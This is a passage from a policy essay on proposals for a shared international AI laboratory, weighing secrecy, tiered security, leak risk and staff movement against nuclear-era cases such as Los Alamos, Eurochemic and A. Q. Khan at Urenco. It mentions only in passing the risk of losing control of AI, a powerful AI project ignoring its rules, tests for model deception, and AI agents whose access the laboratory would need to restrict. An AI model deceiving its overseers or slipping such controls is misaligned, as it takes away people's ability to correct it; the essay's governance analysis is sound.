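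He has since narrowed what he would keep inside the laboratory. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* notes that earlier proposals, including his own, neglected the value of speeding up helpful capabilities. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promote others such as forecasting. This would leave much more work outside the secure laboratory, but he is unsure whether developers can technically separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve some of the safety problems. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

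### Sharing safety research, and Hassabis's version

Rendall and colleagues agree that competition is dangerous but doubt that a single laboratory is the best answer. They argue that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They mention an international monopoly as an option but note that it faces some of the same obstacles as early plans for the international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which they think could succeed even if other cooperation fails. The paper does not discuss how a joint laboratory should employ its staff.

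Rendall and colleagues disagree with Hausenloy and colleagues about publication. They want countries to share methods for keeping AI under control, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues would check such research before it was published, in case it also made AI more capable.

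Each approach makes sense for different kinds of research. A better test for deception may not make a model much more capable, but some safety methods do make models more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly to make it follow human wishes. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified competition between companies. A laboratory would therefore have to judge safety research case by case.

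Demis Hassabis's version of a joint laboratory is the most appealing but the least detailed. In the Davos interview that New Savanna reproduces, he imagined "all the best minds in the world" taking the final steps towards AGI together, with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to decide what people want from the technology. He did not discuss publication, vetting or later employment in that interview. He said that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed to at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was difficult at the moment.

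That same week, Hassabis also said that less open research, along with shortages of components such as memory chips, has limited how fast AI can advance, according to *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026). These limits might act as natural guardrails. If so, rival companies already slow AI down by hiding their methods from each other. This complicates the case for a joint laboratory, which would remove that limit for the people best able to use the methods.

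### Why pooling could make leaks worse

The plans that merge leading developers share a weakness, because pooling lets each participant's staff learn secrets they didn't already know. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have 200 researchers and 20 important secrets, 8 that all five know and 12 that no other company knows. Together they have 68 different secrets. Suppose also that anyone who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it to an outsider in a given year.

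| | Secrets each researcher knows | People who know a given unique secret | Chance that it leaks within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate companies | 20 | 200 | 18% |
| One laboratory, everything shared | 68 | 1,000 | 63% |
| One laboratory, five separate teams | About 14 | 200 | 18% |

If the merged laboratory shared everything internally, each person would have to be about five times less likely to leak for the risk to each unique secret to stay the same. MAGIC's background checks and prison terms are meant to deter leaks, but they would also make the job less attractive.

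Dividing the secrets among five teams would bring the risk back down even if security didn't improve. If the laboratory also made each person five times less likely to leak, the risk would fall to about 4%. This supports Brundage's idea of a trial, but his third step depends on combining what the companies know. One company's training method might work best with another's way of preparing data, and people from both teams would have to talk to find that out. A few directors and engineers would need to understand the whole system. AI agents that worked across the teams would also need access to their code, so the laboratory would have to control what the agents could read and pass on.

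The danger of pooling depends on how many unique secrets the companies have. The surprises that Brundage mentions suggest there are some important ones, but the near-tie between the leading companies' models suggests that few give a lasting advantage. If there are few such secrets, pooling would add little speed and little risk of leaks. If there are many, it would add more of both.

A merged laboratory could spread even more know-how by breaking up. If the five companies shared everything and fell out after two years, each would leave with up to 68 secrets instead of its original 20, without any theft. Brundage suggests that companies build trust gradually. One might contribute 1% of its computing power, another might do the same, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. This works well for chips because a company can take them back, but a company cannot make its partners forget a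 secret. Brundage asks how the partners could wind the project down gracefully if it failed, but he does not answer.

Theft is a further problem. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that one project would have fewer security systems to defend, and probably more money and government help to do it. But some weak points multiply with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several smaller ones. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try earlier and harder to break in. In the example of five companies, the risk of at least one theft was 23% a year. A single laboratory would lose its security advantage if its greater value to attackers raised its own risk above that level.

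Forethought thinks a single Western project would be more likely to keep AI from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal. So containment would probably work better against criminals and small states than against China, which could make the most use of stolen weights or methods.

### Who would control the laboratory?

The main objection to a single laboratory is that whoever controlled it might have too much power. Forethought judges that centralising Western development is "probably net bad" for this reason, though with great uncertainty. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The laboratory would also face less pressure to sell good systems cheaply to everyone else, and it would probably work more closely with the US government than several companies would. Forethought's *AGI and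 World Government* describes an extreme case in which AI advances so quickly that the first project to build AGI determines the world's future and shares its power only if it chooses to.

Belfield accepts that his proposed partnership would concentrate power, but he compares it with a field where only about four companies can afford to compete at the frontier. Going from four projects to one would still be a significant loss, because the four can at least check each other's claims.

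Brundage replies that many people can share control over a laboratory that holds all the most capable systems. CERN already has one main site and many governments in charge, and governments often limit what an electricity monopoly may do. He suggests public input on how the AI should behave and how much risk to take. The most important decisions could require wide agreement, and people chosen at random from the public could make some of them. He also warns that a member with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the laboratory down while its own project caught up.

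The examples of CERN and an electricity company show that shared control is possible, but neither organisation could use its product to overpower the governments that supervise it. Forethought worries that a very powerful AI project could ignore its rules. MacAskill's plan tries to solve this with physical controls, by dividing the weights and giving the leaders of all the founding countries switches that could shut down the data centres. These controls would be harder to ignore than a vote, but MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches.

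His plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to make major decisions without any other country. One reader of Forethought's note on LessWrong called a similar outcome a world dictatorship. Another replied that private companies also concentrate power, and that their chief executives might have more in common with each other than the leaders of several countries would.

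Shared control also makes secrecy harder. Before a government votes on whether to train a more powerful model, it needs people who can understand the evidence and question the laboratory's directors. If 20 member states each sent five experts with full access, 100 more people would know the secrets. If the laboratory kept those experts out, the governments would have to trust the few directors who understood the whole project, so their votes would be a much weaker check on it.

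## Can one laboratory publish some of its work and guard the rest?

A tiered laboratory would publish its less sensitive work and keep the rest in a secure section with vetted staff. Supporters hope it could train people and share results as CERN does, while guarding its most dangerous models about as closely as the secure projects would. The Centre for Future Generations has worked out the idea in the most detail, in reports from 2024 and 2025.

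### The Centre for Future Generations plan

In 2024 Juijn and colleagues proposed a European laboratory with two security tiers. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out who would do the research in each tier. Universities, institutes and companies across Europe would do most of the lower-tier work. Programme directors would choose and fund these partners, much as DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds outside teams for ambitious projects with a deadline. In-house teams would do nearly all the upper-tier work.

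| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Security, on RAND's five levels | 1 to 2: stops amateurs and most opportunistic professionals | 3 to 4: stops criminal gangs, disloyal insiders and most routine operations by the best hacking organisations |
| Typical work | Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), everyday applications | Models above a risk threshold, some cyber defence |
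| Who does it | Mostly partner institutions | Almost always in-house teams |
| Which countries take part | Full and partial members | Full members |

The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more and have votes. They could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years. About €24.5 billion would go on buildings, equipment and 200,000 of Nvidia's double chips, roughly as many chips as four of the EU's planned gigafactories would hold. They chose that number of chips to match the leading companies by 2026, so matching them now would probably cost more. They also budgeted for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. The total, €1.5 billion a year, is about as much as CERN's entire annual revenue.

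Petropoulos and colleagues limit each programme to between five and seven years, but set no contract length for individual researchers and no restrictions on later jobs. If the 3,000 staff stayed for six years on average, 500 would leave each year, and those from the upper tier could go straight to an AI company unless the laboratory added a rule against it. Even if no staff left, the partners' scientists would take techniques back to their own institutions. Companies could lend staff to a programme in return for part of the rights to its results, and those staff would take techniques back too.

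The plan's hiring goals conflict with its security goals. Petropoulos and colleagues want a legal form that lets the laboratory pay competitive salaries and recruit without nationality rules. They point to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, which adopted restrictive hiring conditions. EU auditors reported that it added only 21 staff in 2023, for a total of 36. But the laboratory would test the integrity of employees in its upper tier and watch for disloyal insiders, and the plan allows for widespread security clearances if the models become dangerous enough. Governments often tie clearances to citizenship, so the upper tier might end up with the nationality rules that the plan tries to avoid.

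### Three stages of release

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory release models less freely as the risk grows. At first it would publish its models' weights for anyone to use. If a model were too dangerous for that, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified companies in exchange for funding. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers send requests to models running on its own computers.

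Each step would leave fewer outsiders able to look inside the model and check it.

The laboratory would earn nothing directly from published weights, but Petropoulos and colleagues think selling access to the most dangerous models could bring in more than the programmes cost. This would give the laboratory a financial reason to judge a model too dangerous to publish. CERN has hardly any such incentive, because it earns so little from its results.

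To limit this kind of bias, the plan has a board of outside experts, independent of the executive director, advise on releases. Representatives of the member governments would make the final decision on important releases. But those governments might also share the revenue, which would give them the same temptation as the laboratory.

### One result, from discovery to release

In an imagined example of how the plan might work, a researcher in Turin wants to find out why AI models lose track of long arguments. She spends three months refining her proposal with a panel of experts. The laboratory's leaders approve it and put it in the lower tier because it is interpretability research. Teams in Turin, Zurich and Toronto then start work.

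In the third year, the laboratory's researchers find a pattern inside the model that appears just before it makes a mistake. This is a useful warning sign, so they prepare a paper. Then a doctoral student discovers that training the model to avoid the pattern halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Criminals and rival companies would want this method as much as universities would.

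The leaders could move the project to the upper tier. The researchers would then have to pass security checks and work at the central site, or give up their own project. By this time perhaps twenty people know the result. Some of them have described it to colleagues, and their notes are on lower-tier computers, which an organised criminal gang could probably break into.

If the laboratory publishes the method, everyone has it at once. The laboratory can instead keep the method secret, use it to train models, and release those models in any of the three ways, because customers can use a model without seeing how the laboratory trained it. The method itself has no option between secrecy and publication, because a company that licensed it would have to learn it.

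Moving the project would therefore protect the models better than the idea, which the student could still mention at her next job interview.

### A laboratory for safety research only

Another way to divide the work is to build a public laboratory that researches only safety and to leave the most capable models to companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a laboratory, called the AI Safety Project. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The project would bring together leading researchers and engineers, with plenty of computing power, to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would publish its safety findings. Members could own its commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

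Such a laboratory would have few frontier secrets of its own, but it would need access to companies' secrets. Elliot Jones writes in his essay for Chatham House that it would need the leading models, the data behind them and information about their design. He doubts that companies' voluntary promises of access will mean much without laws to back them. Companies might also be slow to share what they learn about new risks, which would leave the laboratory behind and make it less attractive to researchers.

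Companies can give each other some access to their models without a joint laboratory. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The models were already public, so neither company had to share an unreleased one.

Ho and colleagues warn that the project's staff could copy a model's weights, work out how the company trained it, or train another model to imitate its answers. They suggest dividing up information and giving researchers only as much access as their work needs. Someone who tests a model's behaviour may only need to ask it questions. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but they may be able to use an older model whose secrets matter less.

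Some questions can't be answered with older models, because some abilities appear only in the most advanced ones. Jones also sees an advantage in comparing models from several companies. The people comparing them would learn secrets from each company, which is a smaller version of the problem with merging the companies.

Ho and colleagues also describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would spread access to advanced AI. It would buy or develop systems for people whom companies serve badly, and help countries build the skills and infrastructure to use them. The proposal is modelled partly on Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines.

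The Collaborative would find it harder to separate helpful work from dangerous work, because an AI that can find and repair weaknesses in power stations' software can also help someone attack the stations. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding countries likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, but this would also cut off people there whom the Collaborative might have helped.

### How dual appointments spread know-how

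Even pure safety research can spread dangerous methods. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warn that an international safety project could spread technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and could lead companies to do less safety research themselves. They recommend limiting membership, protecting information and letting companies' safety researchers hold positions at both their company and the project.

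Ho and colleagues suggested dual appointments to stop a joint project from drawing safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. A researcher with two jobs can still warn her company about its own models, but she can also take what she learns at the project back to the company, including work the project means to guard.

Suppose five companies each send 20 researchers to the project part-time. Those 100 people form 4,000 pairs from different companies, and any pair could talk over lunch. Non-compete clauses would not apply, because nobody would have to change jobs. A researcher could also take what she learned back to her company the next morning, before it had lost any of its value.

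Some of this spread is desirable. If a researcher at one company learns a better way to catch a model lying, the public benefits when four other companies use it too. The project could limit unwanted spread by letting part-time researchers see only their own company's models and the results that the project had already cleared for publication. Full-time staff would then make the comparisons that Jones values, and the project would have to watch where they went after leaving.

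### Why the line is hard to hold

Any tiered laboratory has to decide which findings are safe to share. The Centre for Future Generations' plan includes safety research that, like the training method behind ChatGPT, could also make models more capable. Petropoulos and colleagues list more reliable reasoning among the basic research that the laboratory should fund. If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the task about 36% of the time. If a safety team raises that rate to 99%, the model will finish about 61% of the time. It makes half as many mistakes per step, but it can also do much more work on its own, including harmful work.

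Nobody can reliably tell in advance which research will turn out to be sensitive. Seger and colleagues note that people sometimes find new abilities in a model many months after its release. Petropoulos and colleagues would have the leaders choose a programme's tier after only three months of planning, before the research starts. They would also tighten security when tests show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, but those tests might miss a dangerous idea that nobody has yet used to train a model.

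The laboratory could sort individual findings as they appeared, which would be more accurate but slower. Every paper would need a reviewer who understood the research well enough to see how others might misuse it. Many of these reviewers would be upper-tier staff with work of their own.

An engineer who has worked on large training runs in the upper tier also takes tacit knowledge with her when she moves to the lower one. Much of this knowledge is harmless, and it is the sort of skill member states would be paying for. The laboratory could forbid people to return to the lower tier, but then its best engineers could no longer work with the universities.

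The plan includes systems engineers, who would follow all of the laboratory's research, help teams work together and talk to outside companies about possible uses. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DARPA spent between 7% and 9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. The same share of 3,000 staff would be between 210 and 270 people. Access to upper-tier work would make them unusually valuable to a competitor or a spy, but without it they could not help the upper tier. Brundage's idea of dividing secrets by subject would limit what each of them knew, but they would need to know about several subjects to connect them.

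### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

Two companies recently had to decide what to publish and what to withhold. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They are also restricting access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

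Anthropic had been much more open about similar work in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company did the same kind of research in both cases and decided how open to be based on what it found. A laboratory that assigned all its cryptography research to one tier at the start would have put one of these results in the wrong tier.

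Outsiders can check much less of the December announcement than of the July one. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained how such checks work in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which discusses the July findings. For a complete attack like the one on HAWK, anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES attack only saves an attacker some work, so it is harder to check. A computer-checkable proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right thing.

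In December the companies published neither code nor a proof. But the public could see that the US government took the findings seriously, and that both companies had moved up the switch to newer cryptography in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because the companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble otherwise. Outsiders still can't tell from it which systems are at risk or how badly.

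The discoverer of a complete attack can prove that it works without explaining how. Outsiders could create a new key and challenge the company to forge a signature with it. A successful forgery would convince almost everyone, but it would also show attackers which algorithm to study.

The announcement alone gives attackers a hint, just as OpenAI's release of o1 gave DeepSeek one. Attackers also know not to look in the newer post-quantum standards, which should resist quantum computers. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third probably could too. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States also do research.

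Saying so little also caused confusion. On 2 December three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

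A multinational laboratory would find such a disclosure harder to manage. In this case, two companies had to agree with one government. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, about 30 governments could have a say, and each would first have to learn that the weakness existed. Some of them have intelligence services that might prefer to exploit the weakness before anyone fixed it.

The laboratory's safety research would also be hard to check. If it announced that an upper-tier model had passed its tests but kept the tests and the model secret, universities would have to take its word for it. The laboratory could let a few outside experts examine both, but then a few more people would know its secrets.

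### What delay is worth

Supporters of a tiered laboratory can reply that it doesn't have to keep secrets forever. Seger and colleagues argue that models too risky to publish at first may become safe to release once society has better defences. Ho and colleagues also want experts to get a head start on studying new threats.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Open-weight models take roughly three to ten months to catch up with closed ones. Suppose a laboratory discovers a method that makes it easy to attack hospitals' computers, and hospitals protect 10% of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. If the method stays secret for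 three months, 73% of the machines are still vulnerable when attackers learn it, compared with 35% if it stays secret for ten months. But if hospitals protect only 2% a month, 82% are still vulnerable after ten months, so the secrecy has achieved very little.

Cryptography is unusually well suited to delayed publication because people can switch to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. With most other software, maintainers need to know about a flaw before they can fix it, so the laboratory has to tell more people, any of whom might leak it.

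When the secret is a cheaper way to train AI, like the doctoral student's discovery in Turin, there is nothing to repair. A delay could still give safety researchers time to test the stronger models that the method makes possible before rivals start building them. Meanwhile, universities would have to keep using the expensive method, and the student might have no paper to show for her best work. If the laboratory used the delay only to build a stronger model, it would protect its lead and do little for safety.

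Keeping a secret also becomes less useful as rivals catch up. In the Centre for Future Generations' plan, the focus moves to spreading a programme's results when it ends, after five to seven years. A sensitive training method from the first year could be common knowledge among companies long before then, while the laboratory's partner universities still weren't allowed to use it. Reviewing each secret every few months would fit the pace of the field better. Reviewers could release a finding once defenders had finished their work or a competitor had published the same idea.

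## What happened when countries shared nuclear technology with military uses?

CERN's founders kept military research out of their laboratory, so its history can't show what happens when countries share technology that can also be used to make weapons. Countries did share such technology in several nuclear projects. During the Second World War, Britain, Canada and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. In 1957, thirteen European governments founded Eurochemic to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. In the early 1970s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany began to enrich uranium together as Urenco.

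Historians have studied the bomb project and Urenco closely, partly because both leaked so badly. They have written fewer books about projects that kept their secrets, and there are no court records for spies who were never caught. The two cases can therefore show how know-how escapes, but not how often it does.

### The wartime bomb project

Before August 1943, US Army security rules had reduced the exchange of information with Britain to little more than one method of enriching uranium and the use of heavy water in reactors, according to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983). That month Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which restarted cooperation on the atomic bomb. Neither country could share information about the weapon with a third party without the other's consent. After the agreement, 19 scientists from Britain joined Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that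 designed the bomb, and seven of them came to lead groups or sections there.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, compartmentalised it strictly, so many workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they were making. MAGIC, the most secretive of the AI proposals, would divide its work in a similar way. Inside Los Alamos, though, director Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists discussed the whole weapon, because he thought this would help them solve its problems faster.

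Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British and worked on the core of the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier in Santa Fe a description of the entire weapon, with a detailed diagram (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). Open meetings at Los Alamos may have helped him describe the rest of the bomb, but he knew about the core because he worked on it. David Greenglass, a Los Alamos machinist who also spied for the Soviet Union, could supply only rough sketches of the explosive parts and their moulds. Compartmentalisation limited what a machinist could give away, but it could not keep the secret from the people designing the bomb.

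Copying the American bomb took the Soviet team four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Soviet engineers had to create a whole nuclear industry, cast large blocks of explosive without flaws and make the charges detonate evenly. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times more. He later said his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

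Fuchs's documents still helped by giving the Soviet team the confidence to try fewer approaches at once. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, also used American papers to check his own scientists' results, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* describes a much larger benefit, with espionage making the Soviet bomb much faster and cheaper to develop. This is compatible with Khariton's account, since a team can repeat every experiment and still save years by avoiding dead ends, though any estimate of how many years Fuchs saved is a guess.

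Britain had plans for the bomb and scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos. When a US law ended cooperation in 1946, those scientists had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. MacKenzie notes that Fuchs, not yet suspected of spying, was particularly helpful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he had secretly kept some papers. Even so, Britain needed five years, from 1947 to 1952, to test a bomb. In 1944 its planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons, but by early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff.

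One of the worst gaps in British knowledge was in the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium, which the Americans had closed to British scientists. Fakley reports that none of them joined the Los Alamos groups working on it. Back in Britain, none of the scientists knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it or dissolving. This is fairly good evidence that compartmentalisation can hold back tacit knowledge, at least for a few years. But Britain still caught up, and when the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that they had independently developed remarkably similar weapons technology.

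France gained from the project without being a partner in it. The physicist Hans von Halban worked on chain reactions in Paris before the war, then fled to England. In 1942 his team moved from Cambridge to Canada, where it later developed one of the world's first heavy-water reactors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Several French scientists worked with the team at its Montreal laboratory. In July 1944, some of them told Charles de Gaulle about the bomb in a few minutes of private conversation in Ottawa.

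After the war, Lew Kowarski, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Jules Guéron and Pierre Auger left the Canadian project and joined France's new atomic energy commission. Kowarski helped build the country's first reactor, which also used heavy water and started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt, a chemist, led the team that extracted France's first plutonium a year later. The Quebec Agreement could restrict official disclosures, but these men still took their skills home, including some knowledge they had originally brought from France.

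MacKenzie points out that the French participants had worked on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Their experience helped France produce this material, but not design a bomb. The French government committed itself to a weapons programme only in 1954, and France tested its first bomb in 1960.

### Why the plans were not enough

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on these histories in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) to argue that bomb-making in general depends on skill that cannot be written down. If nobody designed a nuclear weapon for perhaps two generations, that skill might die out, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it.

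The first designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the job. Oppenheimer wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Three years later, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. Many of the hardest tasks were practical, such as shaping explosives without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. One designer said a newcomer with a physics background needed five years to become useful. Another had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and found he couldn't. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress the experience designers gained from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but add that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance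 of tacit knowledge.

The spread of the bomb gives their argument weaker support than it first seems to. These are MacKenzie's approximate dates:

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Help with bomb design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed plans, but no people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | About 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
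| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some shredded but readable Soviet data |

Britain had more contact with experienced designers than the Soviet Union or France did, but its bomb took a year longer than the Soviet Union's and as long as France's. Other differences probably mattered more. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff to the bomb programme. France began later, when more information was public. All these countries also had to make their own fissile material, so the dates can't show how long the design alone would have taken.

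Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a clearer test because from 1952 it could use the American stock of fissile material and all the documents from Los Alamos. Its first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed, and one left its test tower standing. But Livermore had chosen an untried design. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes had far less access to Los Alamos documents, and all succeeded at their first tests.

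A more modest version of the argument fits this record better. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that the argument has limits, since later builders know that a bomb is possible and can learn related skills in civilian nuclear power, and someone might find a simpler way to make a crude weapon.

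### Eurochemic

Eurochemic is the closest parallel to a CERN for AI, because its members set out to train each other's engineers in a technology with civilian and military uses. That technology was reprocessing, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the uranium and plutonium for use in new fuel or, in some cases, bombs. According to Eurochemic's history of the project, Europe had only two modest reprocessing plants in the late 1950s, one in Britain and one in France.

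In December 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Turkey and nine other countries signed a convention setting up a joint company at Mol, Belgium, to process irradiated nuclear fuel. The Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels* lists research and the training of specialists among the company's purposes. Another treaty, signed the same day, provided for inspections to keep such joint projects from serving military ends. Inspectors could measure plutonium, but not what an engineer had learned about separating it. The members included Sweden and Switzerland, which were considering nuclear weapons at the time, though neither built any.

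Eurochemic's plant ran from 1966 to 1974 and processed about 220 tonnes of fuel, according to a company report in the Laka Foundation's archive. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019) describes the company as an outstanding contributor to nuclear chemistry in Europe, especially as a training ground. But the agency, whose predecessor set up the company, also says Eurochemic failed to create a joint industrial policy.

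Soon after the Eurochemic plant opened, its biggest partners, France and West Germany, left to develop industrial reprocessing themselves. According to Eurochemic's history, the shared plant could handle at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year and had no chance of competing with large national projects. The company stopped reprocessing at the end of 1974 for economic reasons and later moved into managing radioactive waste.

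The people Eurochemic trained openly took much of its know-how with them when they left. According to a Eurochemic brochure, some early employees went on to important international posts. The effect of this know-how on particular national plants is harder to trace. France already had its plant at Marcoule, so French engineers may have brought more skill to Mol than they took away. West Germany probably gained more, since it did not open its first reprocessing plant, at Karlsruhe, until 1971.

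Engineering companies could also spread know-how beyond Eurochemic's members. The French firm Saint-Gobain helped design Eurochemic's plant at Mol, and in the 1970s its nuclear branch agreed to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. France withdrew from the deal in 1978 because of the weapons risk. Saint-Gobain had also worked on the French plant at Marcoule, so the know-how for the Pakistani plant may not have come from Eurochemic.

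Training was most useful to members that could afford their own plant. Engineers from a small country could return from Mol with excellent skills and have nowhere at home to use them. Members of a CERN for AI could have the same problem if they lack data centres. The richest members could also follow France and West Germany, which left with trained staff and started national projects that made the shared one too small to matter.

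### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Urenco's founders were much more secretive, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in 1970, required all three to agree before a citizen of any other country could see secret centrifuge information. The venture succeeded, and by the end of 2012 it supplied nearly 30 percent of the world enrichment market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

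In May 1972, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, began work at FDO, an engineering subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). According to a British government file summarised in *Part 1* (2021), the Dutch had not asked their partners to approve him, and the file is inconsistent about whether his clearance covered secret papers. He nevertheless spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He took documents home to translate, and colleagues saw him with a notepad in the production area.

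The file contains no sign that Khan had come to the Netherlands to spy. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, two years after he started at FDO, and *Part 1* suggests that this may have changed his intentions. If so, even a careful background check in 1972 could not have detected his plan. He later asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. In 1975 he was removed from the project because of security concerns, and he returned to Pakistan the same year.

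The Dutch investigators' secret report and its published version differed on how much Khan had taken. The secret report, from 1979, concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), an archive on Dutch nuclear power. The version that the government published in 1980 was far more cautious. It said the investigators could not prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secrets, but called it plausible that Pakistan had benefited through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. The full text, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), stayed secret for 26 years.

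The partners also learned of the problem late. Hansard (1980) records a British member of parliament asking in January 1980 why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the security breaches. A government that has let a partner's secrets escape has a reason to say little about it, and many governments could end up in that position in a CERN for AI with 20 or 30 members. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict over procedural errors, according to Dawn.

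Khan knew how the machines worked and who made their parts, and the Carnegie Endowment considers his knowledge of suppliers more important. Pakistan could buy difficult components from firms that already knew how to make them, so it needed less tacit knowledge at home. One Dutch export was 6,500 tubes of special steel, according to the US Embassy in The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980). Khan also kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information after he left. The Wilson Center reports a CIA warning from December 1978 that efforts to block Pakistan's purchases had not been enough.

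The theft helped Pakistan with its hardest problem, making fissile material, but Pakistan then had trouble with the bomb itself. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete, tested design, but MacKenzie cites a report that Pakistan still needed several years to master the explosive system. This supports the argument he makes with Spinardi better than the dates of the first tests do, because the Pakistanis struggled even with a proven design.

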